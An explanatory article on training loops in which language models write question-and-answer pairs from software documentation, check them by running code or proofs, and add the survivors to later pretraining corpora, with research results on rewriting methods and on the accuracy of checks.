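# Training data that models write from documentation, check with tools and feed into later pretraining

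## What the loop is and what it is meant to solve

A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. Programmers use such models to write code and answer questions about it, and the models learned much of that skill from answers that programmers had posted publicly for one another. Programmers now post very few such answers. One proposed replacement is a loop in which a model reads software documentation, writes questions and answers about it, and runs code to check the answers. The answers that pass are added to the text from which a later model learns, and that model can then write questions and answers for the next one.

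Developers train a language model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text, called the corpus, and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens. Continued pretraining is more training of the same kind, but it starts from an already pretrained model and uses a chosen body of text, such as the manuals for a company's own software. Fine-tuning comes later and needs far less data. It trains the model on selected examples, often pairs of a request and a good answer, to teach it how to respond to people.

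Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote. Developers want it for pretraining partly because training on the same text too many times does harm. The lecture slides *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026) put the start of that harm at about four passes over a corpus, or about two for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. Almost any decent text can meet this need. The documentation loop is meant to meet a narrower need for correct, practical answers about new software.

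### The shrinking supply of human answers

Stack Overflow is a website, open since 2008, where programmers post questions and other programmers answer them, vote on the answers and argue in the comments. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) puts the archive at roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and traces its wide use as training material to the open licence on its posts. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, a German trade article, took these monthly counts from the site's own public database:

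| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of the chatbot ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The monthly counts are rough. PPC Land queried the same database in August and got 3,314 for December 2025. The counts also leave out deleted questions. Moderators have had more time to delete old posts than new ones, so the real fall is probably steeper than the table shows.

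Monthly questions had almost halved from their peak by the time ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT did not start the decline. Many programmers blame the site's habit of closing beginners' questions as duplicates. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that a moderators' strike in 2023 and later changes to the site's AI content policy make the data since then harder to interpret. Whatever the cause, the training text has stopped arriving, and the people who wrote the best of it are leaving. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which Kenny Ching followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found the highest-rated ones withdrawing at an accelerating pace.

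Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. In a reply that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'* (2026) reprinted at length, the company conceded that 64% of respondents to its yearly survey visit less often for simple questions, but maintained that developers now ask harder ones and come to verify what an AI told them. If so, each remaining question may be worth more than an average one from 2014. The company has a stake in that view, because it sells its data. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) advertises a product called "Stack Data Licensing". Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told the podcast of the MLOps Community, a network of machine-learning engineers, that OpenAI, Google and other AI labs officially license the data, and in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026)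 he also named Microsoft as a partner. Model developers can therefore still buy the archive, but it won't contain many answers about a library released last month.

Some of the human discussion has moved elsewhere. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer whom ITPro interviewed, now goes to GitHub Issues, the public pages where the developers of a library discuss its faults. One developer's habits are thin evidence, but they suggest that the table overstates the loss. Most of the rest has gone into private chats with AI assistants. Cornelißen rightly points out that an old thread had a date, dissenting replies and the occasional warning that a solution no longer works from version 3 onwards, and that the next person to hit the problem could read all of it. A new library comes with a manual and its source code, but few such threads ever form around it. Cornelißen considers it an open question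 whether models can make up the difference from manuals and code alone. The loop is an attempt to show that they can.

### One turn of the loop

Python's built-in round() function turns 2.3 into 2 and 2.8 into 3. For numbers exactly halfway between two integers, its rule differs from the one most people learn at school. Storchaka (2018), replying to a bug report, quoted the manual's rule that when two choices are equally close, the function takes the even one, so round(0.5) gives 0 and round(1.5) gives 2.

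Suppose a developer gives a model this entry as its seed document, the page it has to write from. The model, called the generator in this role, writes the question "What does round(2.5) return in Python 3?" and wrongly answers 3. The mistake is easy to make. JavaScript rounds 2.5 to 3, as one contributor showed in *Change in Python 3's "round" behavior*, a thread on Python-Dev, the mailing list of Python's developers. Older Python did too. *Document round half to even rule for floats* (Dickinson, 2013) notes that version 2.7 rounds halves away from zero. A corpus with a lot of old code probably has many lines in which 2.5 becomes 3 and only a few that contradict them.

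The next step is the check, which is any test that determines whether a synthetic example is kept. This one is a tool check because the result comes from something outside the model. A program runs round(2.5) in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where faulty code can do no damage, and gets 2. This doesn't match the answer in the pair, so the pair fails.

The developer's system can now drop the pair or correct it. Dropping such pairs is simple, but it removes the questions on which the generator is weakest. Correcting them keeps those questions, and here the system only has to replace 3 with 2, the value Python printed. But if the generator had added "because halves round up", that change would leave an answer that contradicts its own explanation. A person or a model would then have to rewrite the explanation, and running round(2.5) again would not show whether the new one is right.

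The choice of question matters as much as the check. A question about round(1.5) would have been useless, because the school rule and the Python rule both give 2, so a generator that applied the wrong rule would have passed. The manual's examples are 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, so a question about 2.5 also adds a case that isn't on the page. The Python version matters too, because a sandbox with Python 2.7 would have confirmed the wrong answer.

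The corrected pair goes into the next corpus as ordinary text, among trillions of other tokens, and a new model pretrains on that corpus. If the method works, the new model answers 2 where its predecessor answered 3, and it then writes the training data from the next batch of documentation. Researchers call one full cycle of writing, checking and retraining a round.

### Why the check has to add something

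Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gave an early general statement of the idea in a letter of 1 May 2024 in the company's newsletter, *The Batch*. In *Building Models That Learn From Themselves*, Ng (2024) wrote that pretraining a model on its own direct responses does not help it, and compared this to a program trying to learn from labels it had made up itself.

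A little mathematics shows why. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to a piece of text x. Training on text that the model itself produced means looking for a new set of probabilities q that makes the average of −log q(x) over that text as small as possible. With enough text, the smallest value lies at q = p, which is where the model already stands. Training has nothing to pull it towards, apart from the accidents of a limited sample. (Over many rounds those accidents add up, which is one source of model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models that train repeatedly on the output of earlier ones.)

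Checking the generated text changes the distribution that training aims for. If a(x) is the chance that the check accepts x, the accepted text follows p(x)·a(x), rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the generator answers "3" to the question about round(2.5) 70% of the time and "2" otherwise. Training on all its answers teaches it to keep answering in those proportions, while training only on answers that pass a perfect check teaches it to answer "2" every time, with all the new information coming from the check.

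Ng's own proposal was broader than a check. He suggested wrapping the model in an agentic workflow, in which it works in several steps, for instance by criticising and rewriting its own draft. If the result is better than what the model writes in one go, the model can gain from training on it. In his letter, he reported no experiment and mentioned neither documentation nor running code. He gave two precedents, which differ in a way that is important for the loop.

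The loop has two precedents. In chess, a program learns a function that scores a position without looking ahead. It then searches several moves ahead, scoring the positions it reaches, and trains the function to match the search's more accurate score. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model's judgements of other outputs stand in for human feedback. The rules of chess determine exactly what each move leads to, regardless of what the program has learned, but a model that grades a model has no comparable external check. The round(2.5) example is like chess, because the Python interpreter determines the result. A question about which of two libraries is easier to maintain is more like constitutional AI, and the case for the loop is weaker there.

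### What a trillion tokens would cost

Ng considered cost a significant barrier and estimated the price of generating one trillion tokens, about a fifteenth of the Llama 3 corpus, at the public rates of spring 2024. It would have cost $790,000 with Llama-3-70B, an open model run by the chip company Groq, $21 million with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, $30 million with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and $75 million with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Since the budget for training a leading model already exceeded $100 million, Ng called spending a few million more on better data quite feasible.

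The calculation counts only the tokens that end up in the corpus, and Ng noted that a workflow with drafts and revisions generates more than it keeps. Whether his conclusion holds depends on how much more. At ten tokens generated for each one kept, the cheapest model would have cost $7.9 million, still small compared with the training budget, and the most expensive would have cost $750 million.

Prices have fallen a lot since then. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. In their example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science went from 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months. That rate can't be applied directly to Ng's $75 million, because Ng priced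 tokens rather than results. A newer model that reaches the same score with a tenth of the words makes an exam ten times cheaper, but that saving doesn't help a developer who needs a trillion tokens of text. The decline also slows with age, from 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32% a quarter two years later. Generating text as good as that of 2024 surely costs much less now, but the 13-fold figure doesn't show how much less.

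### Neighbouring methods

Several established methods share parts with the loop, and large developers mix them. Alibaba has trained its Qwen models on text that other models wrote, and OpenAI has done the same for GPT-5. Much of the evidence about the loop comes from these methods, so it helps to know how each one differs from the loop.

Distillation is training a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. Ng already described it as common practice in 2024, and Stack Overflow's *Brain Drain* gives the example of phi-1, a small Microsoft model that learned to program partly from exercises and textbook-like text generated by stronger OpenAI models. Distillation usually happens once. The smaller model can approach the stronger one's performance on the material, but then the gains run out because all the training data comes from the stronger model. If the stronger model wrongly gives round(2.5)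 in Python 3 as 3, the smaller one will learn the same error. Successful distillation is therefore weak evidence that a model can improve the next model of its own size.

Fine-tuning on synthetic pairs can use the same writing and checking steps as the loop, but the pairs train only one already pretrained model, in a small, late stage. The pretraining corpus doesn't change, so the next model starts without them. Fine-tuning experiments can show that checked pairs are useful training data, but not what happens when such pairs make up a noticeable part of a pretraining corpus or when a model trained on them writes the next batch.

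Reinforcement learning with tests does not use a written corpus. The model attempts a programming task many times, a program runs tests on each attempt, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. The attempts are discarded after the update. This method uses the same strong check as the loop, and some people see it as the better solution to the shortage of human answers. In an anonymous thread on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, one contributor proposed it, and another asked how a model would ever arrive at a correct answer about a new language without good reference material. The doubt is fair, because tests can only reward an answer that the model produces at least occasionally, and a model that has never seen a new library's functions is unlikely to guess their names. A model that has the manual while it practises can get past that obstacle, because the manual contains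 the names. The two methods then differ mainly in that reinforcement learning produces one improved model, while the loop produces text that any later model can learn from, including any errors the check missed.

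## Writing questions and answers from documentation

Adding a new library's manual directly to the training text, without writing questions from it, works badly. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, using 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. They continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on those texts, then gave it multiple-choice questions about them without the texts at hand. It answered 38.15% correctly, compared with 39.49% before the extra training. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

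By their account, a model needs hundreds to thousands of differently worded statements of a fact to learn it. Lecture notes, forum threads and code easily provide that many for linear algebra, but a function in a library released last month has one entry in one manual. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation by the same first author, still called learning from small, specialised corpora "highly data-inefficient".

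Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, ran into the problem with a real API, the set of functions that a library offers to programmers. They took 67 functions and other named items from a version of the Python library cyclopts that was newer than the models' training data. Their corpus listed each item's signature, the line that gives its name and its parameters in order, three times. Training brought the loss down to 0.33, which means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 72%. It had more or less memorised the listings. Yet when asked in plain English for, say, the name of a function's second parameter, a 4-billion-parameter model was right 2.7% of the time.

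They then added sentences that gave the same order in prose, such as "takes a first, then b", without adding new facts or using the test's wording. The same model now scored 31%, and a smaller and a larger one scored 35% and 31%. Liu and colleagues were testing a way to update a compressed model without altering the file its developer released, so ordinary continued pretraining might give different absolute scores, but the gap in scores between the two corpora is large.

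It is unclear whether the models could then program with cyclopts. They almost never completed a line of code with the right parameter. But untrained models of the same sizes also failed on csv and json, standard Python modules they had certainly seen, so the test mostly measured whether a model could follow the test's unusual instruction. On an easier test, which ranked the true parameter name against alternatives, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14.3% to 37.9%, where chance was 10.6%.

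The order in which training text states a fact also affects which questions a model can answer. In a second corpus, of medical facts, every sentence put the drug or its ingredient before the illness. Models trained on it could name a drug's ingredient almost every time, but could name the drug for a given illness only 4–8% of the time. Adding one sentence per drug with the illness first largely fixed this in three Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, but not in four other models, and the researchers do not explain why. A generator working from a manual should therefore write both "What does round() do?" and "Which function rounds a number?"

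### From a manual page to a set of pairs

The developers of Fedora Copr, a build service for Fedora Linux, published the prompts they used to turn Fedora's packaging guidelines into question-and-answer pairs for fine-tuning.

The documentation is first split into seed documents, though Fedora's guidelines were short enough to use whole. For longer material, the developers suggest cutting at section headings or after a set number of sentences. Headings are probably safer for API manuals, because a warning that a function changed in some version often comes at the end of its entry, and a cut just before it would give the generator the rule without the exception.

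To choose which functions to cover, Liu and colleagues listed those in the installed library with Python's code inspection tools, so the list could not become outdated as a manual can. They also measured what a model knew before training it. In a test on eight Python libraries, training added an average of 10.7 points on the seven where the model had started below 28%. It added only 2.7 points on requests, a popular library for fetching web pages, where the model had started at 31.1%. The training loss fell normally on requests too, so the loss alone would not have revealed the smaller gain. One library is weak evidence for a threshold, but measuring first seems worthwhile because it takes minutes, while training takes hours.

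The Fedora prompt then tells the model to write questions about concrete details that a reader can understand without the page, and forbids questions about the document's own title, author or revision history. A separate prompt rewords each question several times and keeps the answer the same. This is an easy way to produce more pairs, but the fact always appears in the same words. Liu and colleagues' work suggests that this wastes some of the effort. With 10,000 invented facts, a model that saw each fact 24 times in one wording recalled 22–24% of them. Showing each fact in four wordings, six times each, raised recall to 31%. Showing each of the four wordings 24 times raised it to 92%, though with four times as much training.

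Grounding is how closely the generator must stick to the seed document. Fedora applies the strictest form, requiring every answer to be a word-for-word quotation. Each pair also carries the name of its source file, so a simple text search could catch any answer that isn't on the page. This rule makes the question about round(2.5) impossible. A generator that may go beyond the page can write that question, but it may answer it incorrectly.

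Kou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built AutoDoc, described in *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge*, to write API documents from Stack Overflow posts with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They checked its output by hand for 48 APIs and judged 96.2% of the statements correct. Of the 38 wrong statements, five repeated an error in a post, 14 misread a correct post, and 19 had no source. For example, GPT-4o invented a delete() method for Java's LinkedList. These inventions were most common where posts were scarce, as they are for a new library, and accuracy fell from 99.1% for the most popular APIs to 91.1% for the least popular.

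The last part of the writing step is removing duplicates. When Kou and colleagues switched off the stage that merges repeated statements, the share of unique statements in ten test documents dropped from 87.6% to 59.3%. But they were writing for human readers, who need each fact only once. A model learns from seeing the same fact many times in different words, so a developer should remove question-answer pairs with matching wording rather than pairs with the same meaning.

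### Connecting the facts on a page

Rewording has limits, because there are only so many ways to restate a sentence. Yang and colleagues' method, EntiGraph, gets its variety from combinations:

1. Give a model one document and have it list the important entities in it, such as people, objects and concepts.
2. Pick two or three entities from the list.
3. Give the model the document again and have it explain how those entities relate to each other there. Save the explanation.
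4. Repeat with other pairs and triples, then move on to the next document.

A list of n entities yields n(n−1)/2 pairs and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples, so 30 entities give 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. The explanations are also more than paraphrases. For example, the Python manual's entry on round() includes the ideas that a tie goes to the even choice and that computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. Together they explain why round(2.675, 2) returns 2.67. The even rule would give 2.68 for a tie, but the stored number is slightly below 2.675, so there is no tie.

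EntiGraph used GPT-4 to turn the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, about 350 times as many. After continued pretraining on this corpus, Llama 3 8B answered 56.22% of the questions correctly, up from 39.49%. GPT-4 scored 51.30% without the texts. Each doubling of the synthetic corpus added roughly the same number of points. Accuracy rose much more slowly with plain rephrasing, which the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens.

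Most of the gain probably came from the documents rather than from GPT-4's own knowledge. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much weaker generator, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the score rose at the same rate from a lower starting point. Training alone still didn't beat retrieval. The original model scored 60.35% when a search system fetched the relevant passages for it, and the trained model scored 62.60% with the same help. A programmer who has the manual may get better results by giving it to the model than by retraining the model on it.

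They also offer a small mathematical model of why rearranging old facts helps. Suppose there are V entities, and the documents state the relation between any given pair with a small probability p. The model knows exactly the relations it has read. At each step the generator picks two entities at random. If a chain of stated relations leads from one to the other, it writes the connection out, and the model learns it. After t steps the share of pairs that the model knows is approximately

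p + C · (1 − Σₖ μ(k) · (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here C depends on how many pairs have a chain connecting them. The pairs fall into groups, where μ(k) is the share of connectable pairs in group k and aₖ is the speed at which the generator covers that group. As t grows, the sum shrinks to zero and the share levels off at p + C. More text brings the model closer to that ceiling but can't raise it, because text written from a manual can't link two functions that nothing in the manual links.

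The connecting step could also introduce errors. Yang and colleagues checked 150 of the generated sentences by hand. About half were matters of opinion, and nearly all the rest were true. They attribute this accuracy partly to the simplicity of the texts and expect more inventions with texts such as research papers. An API manual leaves less room for error than a short story, and a plausible sentence about how two functions interact can easily be false.

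### Letting the model choose how to study

EntiGraph applies the same procedure to every document. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2026) introduces Active Reading, a method developed at Meta in which the model first proposes ways to study a particular document and then carries out each proposal separately. For an article about a scientific prize, the proposals included a timeline of the winners, links to what each winner was known for, and a song with the winners' names in it. In one version, the prompt also told the model what kind of test to expect.

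Lin and colleagues gave each method the same budget of about 4 billion generated words, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the result, and tested it without the documents. One test used obscure questions that Wikipedia answers, the other questions about figures in company reports:

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Company reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
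| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, prompt describing the test | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, but the right document supplied with the question | 65.9% | 84.7% |

Question-and-answer pairs, the format the loop uses, did well on Wikipedia and are a stronger baseline for EntiGraph than rephrasing was. Lin and colleagues left EntiGraph out of their comparison because Yang and colleagues, who created it, had found that EntiGraph generalised better than synthetic question-and-answer pairs but scored lower.

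Active Reading may have performed best because its texts about the same document repeated less wording, which fits the other evidence for variety. Coverage of the answers doesn't seem to explain the result, since the question-and-answer pairs covered the most answers in a test on 100 questions. The link to wording is still a correlation, and nobody has varied only the wording while keeping the content fixed at this scale.

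When the researchers added four and then sixteen times as many other Wikipedia articles, the model recalled far less of the original ones. Recall recovered once they raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and mixed in a lot of ordinary pretraining text. They then generated a trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those tokens and an equal amount of ordinary text. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3 to 23.5, ahead of the 17.1 scored by a Llama model fifty times its size. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the loop's retraining step, but it covers a single round with no tool check.

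One side result supports using a generator similar to the model being trained. The 8-billion-parameter model learned more from text written by a model of its own size (66.3%) than from text written by a 70-billion-parameter model (62.3%). The larger model also learned more from text written by a model of its own size. Lin and colleagues suspect that a model learns best from text close to what it already understands, but they have not tested this.

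### Format, source and size of generator

Free generation, in which a model writes textbook-like text from a list of topics, can't teach a library that the generator has never seen. Even for familiar subjects, it has little advantage over rewriting existing text. DatologyAI (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, compared the two by training a model of about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Good web text alone gave an average of 45.5% on 14 general tests. Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a fairly large model wrote from chosen topics, raised that to about 47%, as did plain summaries of web pages written by a smaller model. Much of the benefit of free generation seems to come from condensing information, which a model can also do by summarizing existing pages.

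DatologyAI's rewriting method, BeyondWeb, reached 50.4%. The company sells data curation and BeyondWeb is part of its product, so that figure deserves more caution than the comparison between summaries and Cosmopedia. The quality of the source pages made only a small difference. Rewritten good pages gave 49.2% and rewritten ordinary pages gave 48.6% when each was mixed with the same good web text.

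Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Hugging Face, compared formats more systematically in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They had models rewrite the same web pages in different ways, trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on each result mixed half and half with ordinary text, and averaged its scores on 12 tests. The model trained on the best ordinary web corpus scored 13.77 out of 100. All the scores are low because the models are tiny.

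| Rewritten as | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maths problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied question-and-answer pairs | 14.58 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| Condensed versions | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |

Formats that pose and answer questions did well, but Niklaus and colleagues warn that part of the gain may come from the training text's resemblance to the tests. For all four of their own formats, training on synthetic text alone was worse than mixing it with other text, by two points for tutorials. In a separate sweep, scores peaked when synthetic text made up 60–80% of the corpus.

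Large generators brought almost no benefit. By this measure, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 produced slightly worse maths problems than the one-billion-parameter version. The researchers used a 1.7-billion-parameter model for their final dataset, FinePhrase, and produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of processor time. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $44,000, roughly a ninth of Ng's lowest 2024 estimate for the same amount of text.

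The loop can't simply adopt that recipe, though. In a sample of 1,000 maths problems, Alibaba's Qwen 3 always included a solution, while Hugging Face's SmolLM2 gave a complete one only 68% of the time. Models nevertheless learned more from SmolLM2's text. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to template collapse: 115 of Qwen's outputs began with identical text, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Variety mattered more than consistency, which agrees with Active Reading. But SmolLM2's text did better even with nearly a third of its solutions incomplete, so these tests are poor at detecting whether the training answers were right. None of the 12 tests involves programming. The results support using many formats, and a small generator for restating a page. The generator's size may matter much more for questions that go beyond the page, where wrong answers do the damage.

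### What a manual leaves out

Every method so far works from what the documents contain, and Kou and colleagues built AutoDoc because official API documents are often obsolete or incomplete. From earlier research they drew up seven types of knowledge that programmers look for. Here each one has a question about round() as an example:

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | What the API does | What does round(2.5) return? |
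| Concept | The ideas behind it | What is rounding half to even? |
| Pattern | Common uses, with code | How do I round every price in a list? |
| Directive | Good practice and things to avoid | Should I use round() on money? |
| Performance | Speed and memory | Is it fast enough for ten million numbers? |
| Environment | Required versions and settings | Which versions of Python return 2? |
| Alternative | Other APIs for the same job | What can I use if halves must go up? |

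The official documentation lacked 34.4% of the correct statements that AutoDoc extracted from Stack Overflow. For the most popular APIs, it lacked 41.6%.

A generator with only the manual entry for round() can answer the functionality and concept questions, and it can usually put together a pattern from the examples. It can answer the other four types of question only if the manual's writers included the answer. Advice on proper use is fairly common in Java's official documents, but the research that Kou and colleagues reviewed found that official documents barely cover environment. This gap matters for the loop because some answers, like the one about round(2.5), depend on the version.

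A prompt that demands all seven types from every page is therefore likely to make the generator invent material. AutoDoc's prompt let GPT-4o reply "No such knowledge" when a post didn't contain what it was looking for, and the same option would suit a generator working from a manual. The developer can also add the source code, the list of changes between versions and public discussion of faults to the seed document, which would answer many environment questions and some about performance. Programmers' experience of what goes wrong in practice is harder to replace, and AutoDoc could collect it only because people had already written it down.

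## Checking the answers with tools

Some of the pairs that a generator writes from a manual will be wrong, and a pretraining corpus needs far more pairs than people could read, so programs have to do most of the checking. A program can check code in an answer in several ways, but the checks that take little compute establish much less than those that take more.

Suppose the question is "In Python, how many days are there from 1 to 3 March, counting both dates?" The right answer is 3, but the obvious code, which subtracts the first date from the last, prints 2. This table lists six checks, roughly from weakest to strongest, each with a wrong answer that would still pass it.

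| Check | What a pass establishes | Wrong answer that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The code parses | The text is valid Python | Code that calls datetime.days_between(), which doesn't exist |
| The names exist | The installed library has every function the code calls | Code that gives a date as text where Python needs numbers, and crashes |
| The code runs | It doesn't crash on this input | Code that prints 2 |
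| It passes unit tests | It gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Code that prints 2, with a test that expects 2 |
| Repeated runs agree | Chance and timing didn't visibly affect the result | Code that prints 2 every time |
| A proof checker accepts it | It meets a formal specification for every permitted input | Code that meets a specification asking for the last date minus the first |

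Most research on these checks measures which programs pass but does not train a model on those programs. The studies that do are covered at the end of the section.

### From parsing to repeated runs

Parsing removes very little, because current models rarely make syntax errors. *TAM-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models maintain unit tests, found few. For most models, over 60% of the unusable outputs failed during execution.

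Checking names removes much more than parsing does. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 Python files that models had written for fast-changing libraries such as LangChain. It found 228 mistakes, spread over 84 of the files, in the import statements, which are the lines that load parts of a library. In 93 cases the component existed but the model looked for it in the wrong part of the library, in 79 the import was missing, and in 28 the model had invented the component. The rest were outdated or unused imports. A parser would have accepted all 228 mistakes, because they are valid Python.

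A Java compiler rejects a call to a method that doesn't exist, but Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so a check can miss a wrong name in code it never runs. The result also depends on the installed version. Majdoub and colleagues give the example of PyPDFLoader, a LangChain component whose location differs between older and current versions. A pair that passes today may therefore be wrong after the next reorganisation, so it should include the version it was correct for.

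Running the code was enough to answer the question about round(2.5). For a function that has to work on many inputs, one successful run shows only that it didn't crash on one of them. Unit tests also compare the result with an expected one, which somebody has to supply.

Repeated runs complement unit tests. When a Python program prints a set of words, for example, their order can change from run to run, because Python arranges them using a new random seed each time it starts. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, fixed that seed so that the same code always gave the same result. This stops a correct program from failing by chance. But if the seed is fixed for a pair about documentation, a model might learn an order that holds only for that seed. Running the code with several seeds and dropping the pairs whose output changes seems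 safer there.

### What a proof establishes

A proof covers every input, whereas a unit test covers only those somebody tried. In *VERIBASE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, on 4,191 short programming tasks. Each task came with a formal specification, an exact statement in Lean of what the program must do. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote each program and then a proof that it met the specification, and revised both whenever Lean reported an error. It succeeded on 3,835 tasks, or 91.5%.

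Zhang and colleagues also rejected files that contained placeholders or unauthorised axioms. Lean lets users leave a placeholder where a proof should be and add new axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A model could use either to "prove" anything.

Once a program passes, almost the only remaining doubt is whether the specification is right. A sorting function must return the same items it was given, in order. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and Lean will accept the proof. In VeriBase the specification was an input to the system, so the proofs show that the code matches the specification, but not that the specification matches the original question.

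Coverage is now a bigger obstacle than cost. Zhang and colleagues spent about $431 on model use, including failed attempts. About $62 of that went on turning the finished proofs into a reusable library, which leaves roughly nine cents for each task attempted. But the tasks were small, and more than half of the resulting library is about lists. On three other sets of tasks, with 30 minutes per task and no library to draw on, three recent models succeeded 63% of the time on average. Proving something about a library written in another language also requires someone to first describe that library's behaviour in Lean. A library released last month has no such description, so unit tests are the strongest check available for most pairs in the loop.

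### How clean the kept data is

Unit tests let some wrong answers through and reject some right ones. Three numbers determine how much this matters. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the check accepts, and f the false accept rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of kept answers that are right, called purity here, is

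purity = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers and 600 are right, so p = 0.6. A check that keeps 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) keeps 540 of them. If it also keeps 10% of wrong answers (f = 0.1), it keeps 40 of the 400, and purity, the share of kept answers that are right, is 540 out of 580, or 93%. If f is 0.4, it keeps 160 wrong answers, and purity drops to 77%. Without a check, purity would be 60%.

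By the same formula, the ratio of right to wrong answers among those kept is p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f. The check affects only t/f, which is 9 when f is 0.1 and 2.25 when f is 0.4. Reducing f therefore usually raises purity more than increasing t does. In the example with f at 0.4, accepting every right answer would raise purity from 77% to 79%, while halving f would raise it to 87%.

The generator's accuracy matters just as much, which is a problem for new libraries. If only 20% of its answers about an unfamiliar library are right, the check with f = 0.1 gives a purity of 69%, and the one with f = 0.4 gives 36%. A check that works well on familiar material can therefore leave mostly wrong answers about a new library.

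The formula also treats f as a fixed property of the check, and in practice it depends on who wrote the answers. The evidence for this comes from HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python tasks. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a tool called EvalPlus that raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. If a program that passes all the new tests counts as right, their results give both the purity and the false accept rate of the old tests:

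| Model | Passed the old tests | Passed the new tests | Purity of the old tests | False accept rate of the old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 86% | 7% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 87% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 86% | 51% |

GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes than StarCoder, but a larger share of them, about half, passed the old tests. These effects nearly cancel, so purity hardly changes. The sample is small (GPT-4 wrote about 39 wrong programs, of which 20 passed), but the pattern makes sense, since a better programmer's remaining mistakes tend to be subtle. A developer who measures f with one generator should measure it again after switching to a better one.

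DeepMind's researchers had found a worse case a year earlier while building AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), they took 50 problems that a small model had apparently solved and read one accepted solution to each. With the tests they had collected from the web, 62% of those solutions were wrong. After they generated more tests and dropped problems with too few, 4% were wrong. These are shares of the accepted solutions, not values of f, so purity was 38% at first and 96% afterwards. One reason the first error rate was so high is that the model had up to a million attempts at each problem. Almost all attempts at a hard problem are wrong, so even a small f lets some of them through.

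### Mistakes that the answer and the test share

The model usually has to write the tests in the loop as well. For the earlier question about 1 to 3 March, it might write code that subtracts the dates, and it could go wrong in two ways.

The model may have interpreted the question correctly, as counting both dates, but wrongly treated Python's subtraction as including them both. It then writes a test that expects 3, the code returns 2, the test fails, and the system discards the pair. If the model instead overlooked "counting both dates", it writes a test that expects 2, the same code passes, and the pair goes into the corpus. Running the code exposes a mistake about the library, because the library's behaviour doesn't depend on the model's assumptions, but it can't expose a misread question, because nothing in the sandbox depends on what the question means. Only a person or another model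 that rereads the question could catch that error.

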